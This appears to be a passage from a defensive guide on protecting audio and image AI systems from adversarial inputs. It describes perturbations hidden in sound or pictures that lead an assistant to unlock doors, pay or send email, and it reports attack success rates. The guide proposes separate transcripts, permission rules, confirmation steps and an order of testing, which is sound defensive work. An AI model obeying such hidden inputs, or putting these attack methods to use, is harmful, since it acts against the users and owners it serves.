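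The service can reduce false warnings by checking only pictures that are about to trigger an important action, such as a payment. If 1,000 pictures a day lead to a payment, a false-warning rate of 1% means about ten extra reviews a day, which one person could handle. Reviewing 10,000 pictures a day would take a large team.

#### A separate transcript

For speech, the equivalent check is a separate speech-recognition program. If the audio model appears to have received "unlock the door" but the program's transcript contains a question about the weather, the system should not act. The program should not use the same encoder as the audio model, so a Whisper transcript may be a poor check on a model with a Whisper encoder.

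The comparison should also take place outside the language model. If the model receives the transcript as extra text, it may still follow the sound instead. An ordinary program can require the command to appear in both outputs before allowing any action. Accents, background noise and unusual names will cause some disagreements even without an attack, and a transcript doesn't help with music or other non-speech sounds.

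One version of this check needs only one speech recogniser, used twice. According to Roh and colleagues, the 2021 detector WaveGuard transcribes a sound before and after altering it, and flags the sound if the transcription changes. An attack that survives the alteration would pass this check. On Qwen2.5-Omni with banking requests, the compression-resistant attack succeeded 82% of the time both before and after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, so comparing the two outputs would rarely have revealed it.

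### Limiting what an input can authorise

Safety training cannot replace these checks, because the language model can't distinguish an altered recording from a genuine spoken request to unlock the door if both reach it as the same vectors. The model can learn to refuse requests that are harmful no matter who makes them, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. But unlocking a door is harmful only if the wrong person asks, and the model can't determine from the vectors who asked.

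A permission rule can use information that does not pass through the encoder, such as which account made the request, where a file came from or whether someone pressed a button. Suppose a home assistant may answer questions and switch on lights when it hears a request, but may unlock the door only after the owner confirms on a phone. An attacker hides a sound in a video, which makes the assistant interpret the user's next sentence as "unlock the door". The owner declines the request on the phone, so the attack does little harm even though it succeeded against the encoder.

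Confirmation works only if the attacker can't forge it. A spoken "yes" passes through the same encoder as the command, so an attacker might be able to produce both. Ordinary program code should also generate the confirmation message, including the actual recipient, item and price, because the language model may repeat its mistake if it writes the message.

An attack can also succeed when the user's identity has been verified. A universal perturbation is added to a real user's speech, so a voice check may correctly recognise the user while the model misinterprets what they said. Similarly, an employee may sign in properly and then ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an altered picture. The system should give the picture no more authority than the web page, which has none, even though the employee made the request.

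Developers can also restrict an agent's tools before any request arrives. An agent that compares products may need to read their pages, but not to pay. The developer can leave the payment tool out of that part of the system and require a separate step that shows the user the order. A false description could still lead the agent to recommend the wrong product, but the agent could not complete the purchase.

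Few experiments have measured how much permissions reduce the harm. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Voxtral-Mini tended to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but this stopped only some attacks, and the model itself determined when to ask. A rule in ordinary code would require confirmation every time, although users who get many requests may start approving them without reading them.

Restricting permissions also can't help when the answer itself causes the harm. Roh and colleagues tested a simulated interview system in which the attacker's text was a strong recommendation to advance the candidate. The recommendation was the system's intended output, so there was no tool to restrict. Content moderation and descriptions for blind users have the same problem. These systems depend more on a robust encoder, independent checks and human review.

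### An order of work

The table gives a sensible order of work for the owner of a modular system. The last column separates measured results from arguments that still need testing.

| Step | What to do | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the encoders | Record each encoder's source and version, any further training, and every product that uses it | Good for images: one altered picture can disrupt several models that share an encoder. Little direct evidence for audio |
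| 2. Test with the exact encoder | Measure targeted and untargeted attacks on the complete system | Strong: success rates vary widely between models, even models with the same encoder |
| 3. Run adaptive tests | Repeat the attacks with every defence included in the computation | Strong for robust image encoders and audio compression. Missing for the picture treatments above |
| 4. Set permissions | Require confirmation, check the source of each input and remove unnecessary tools | Strong argument, but little measurement |

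The list of encoders should come first because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a multimodal model can inherit the weaknesses of the encoder it reuses. The owner should also record the image size, any tiling and any separate text channel, since each can change whether an attack works. If a supplier does not reveal its encoder, the owner can test with several surrogates, but a low success rate is weak evidence of how an attacker with the right encoder would do.

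The tests need two controls that many published studies lack: unaltered inputs and random noise of the same size as the attack. The owner should also measure how much each defence reduces performance on ordinary inputs, especially small text, quiet speech and unfamiliar accents. For a system that acts, the owner should count the action it takes rather than the description it gives.

Permissions come last in the table because the owner first needs to know which inputs can reach which tools. But the owner should require confirmation for the most dangerous actions (payments, unlocking and deletion) without waiting for the tests to finish. The case for confirmation doesn't depend on any attack's success rate, and confirmation remains useful after the supplier changes the encoder, while the attack tests need repeating after every such change.
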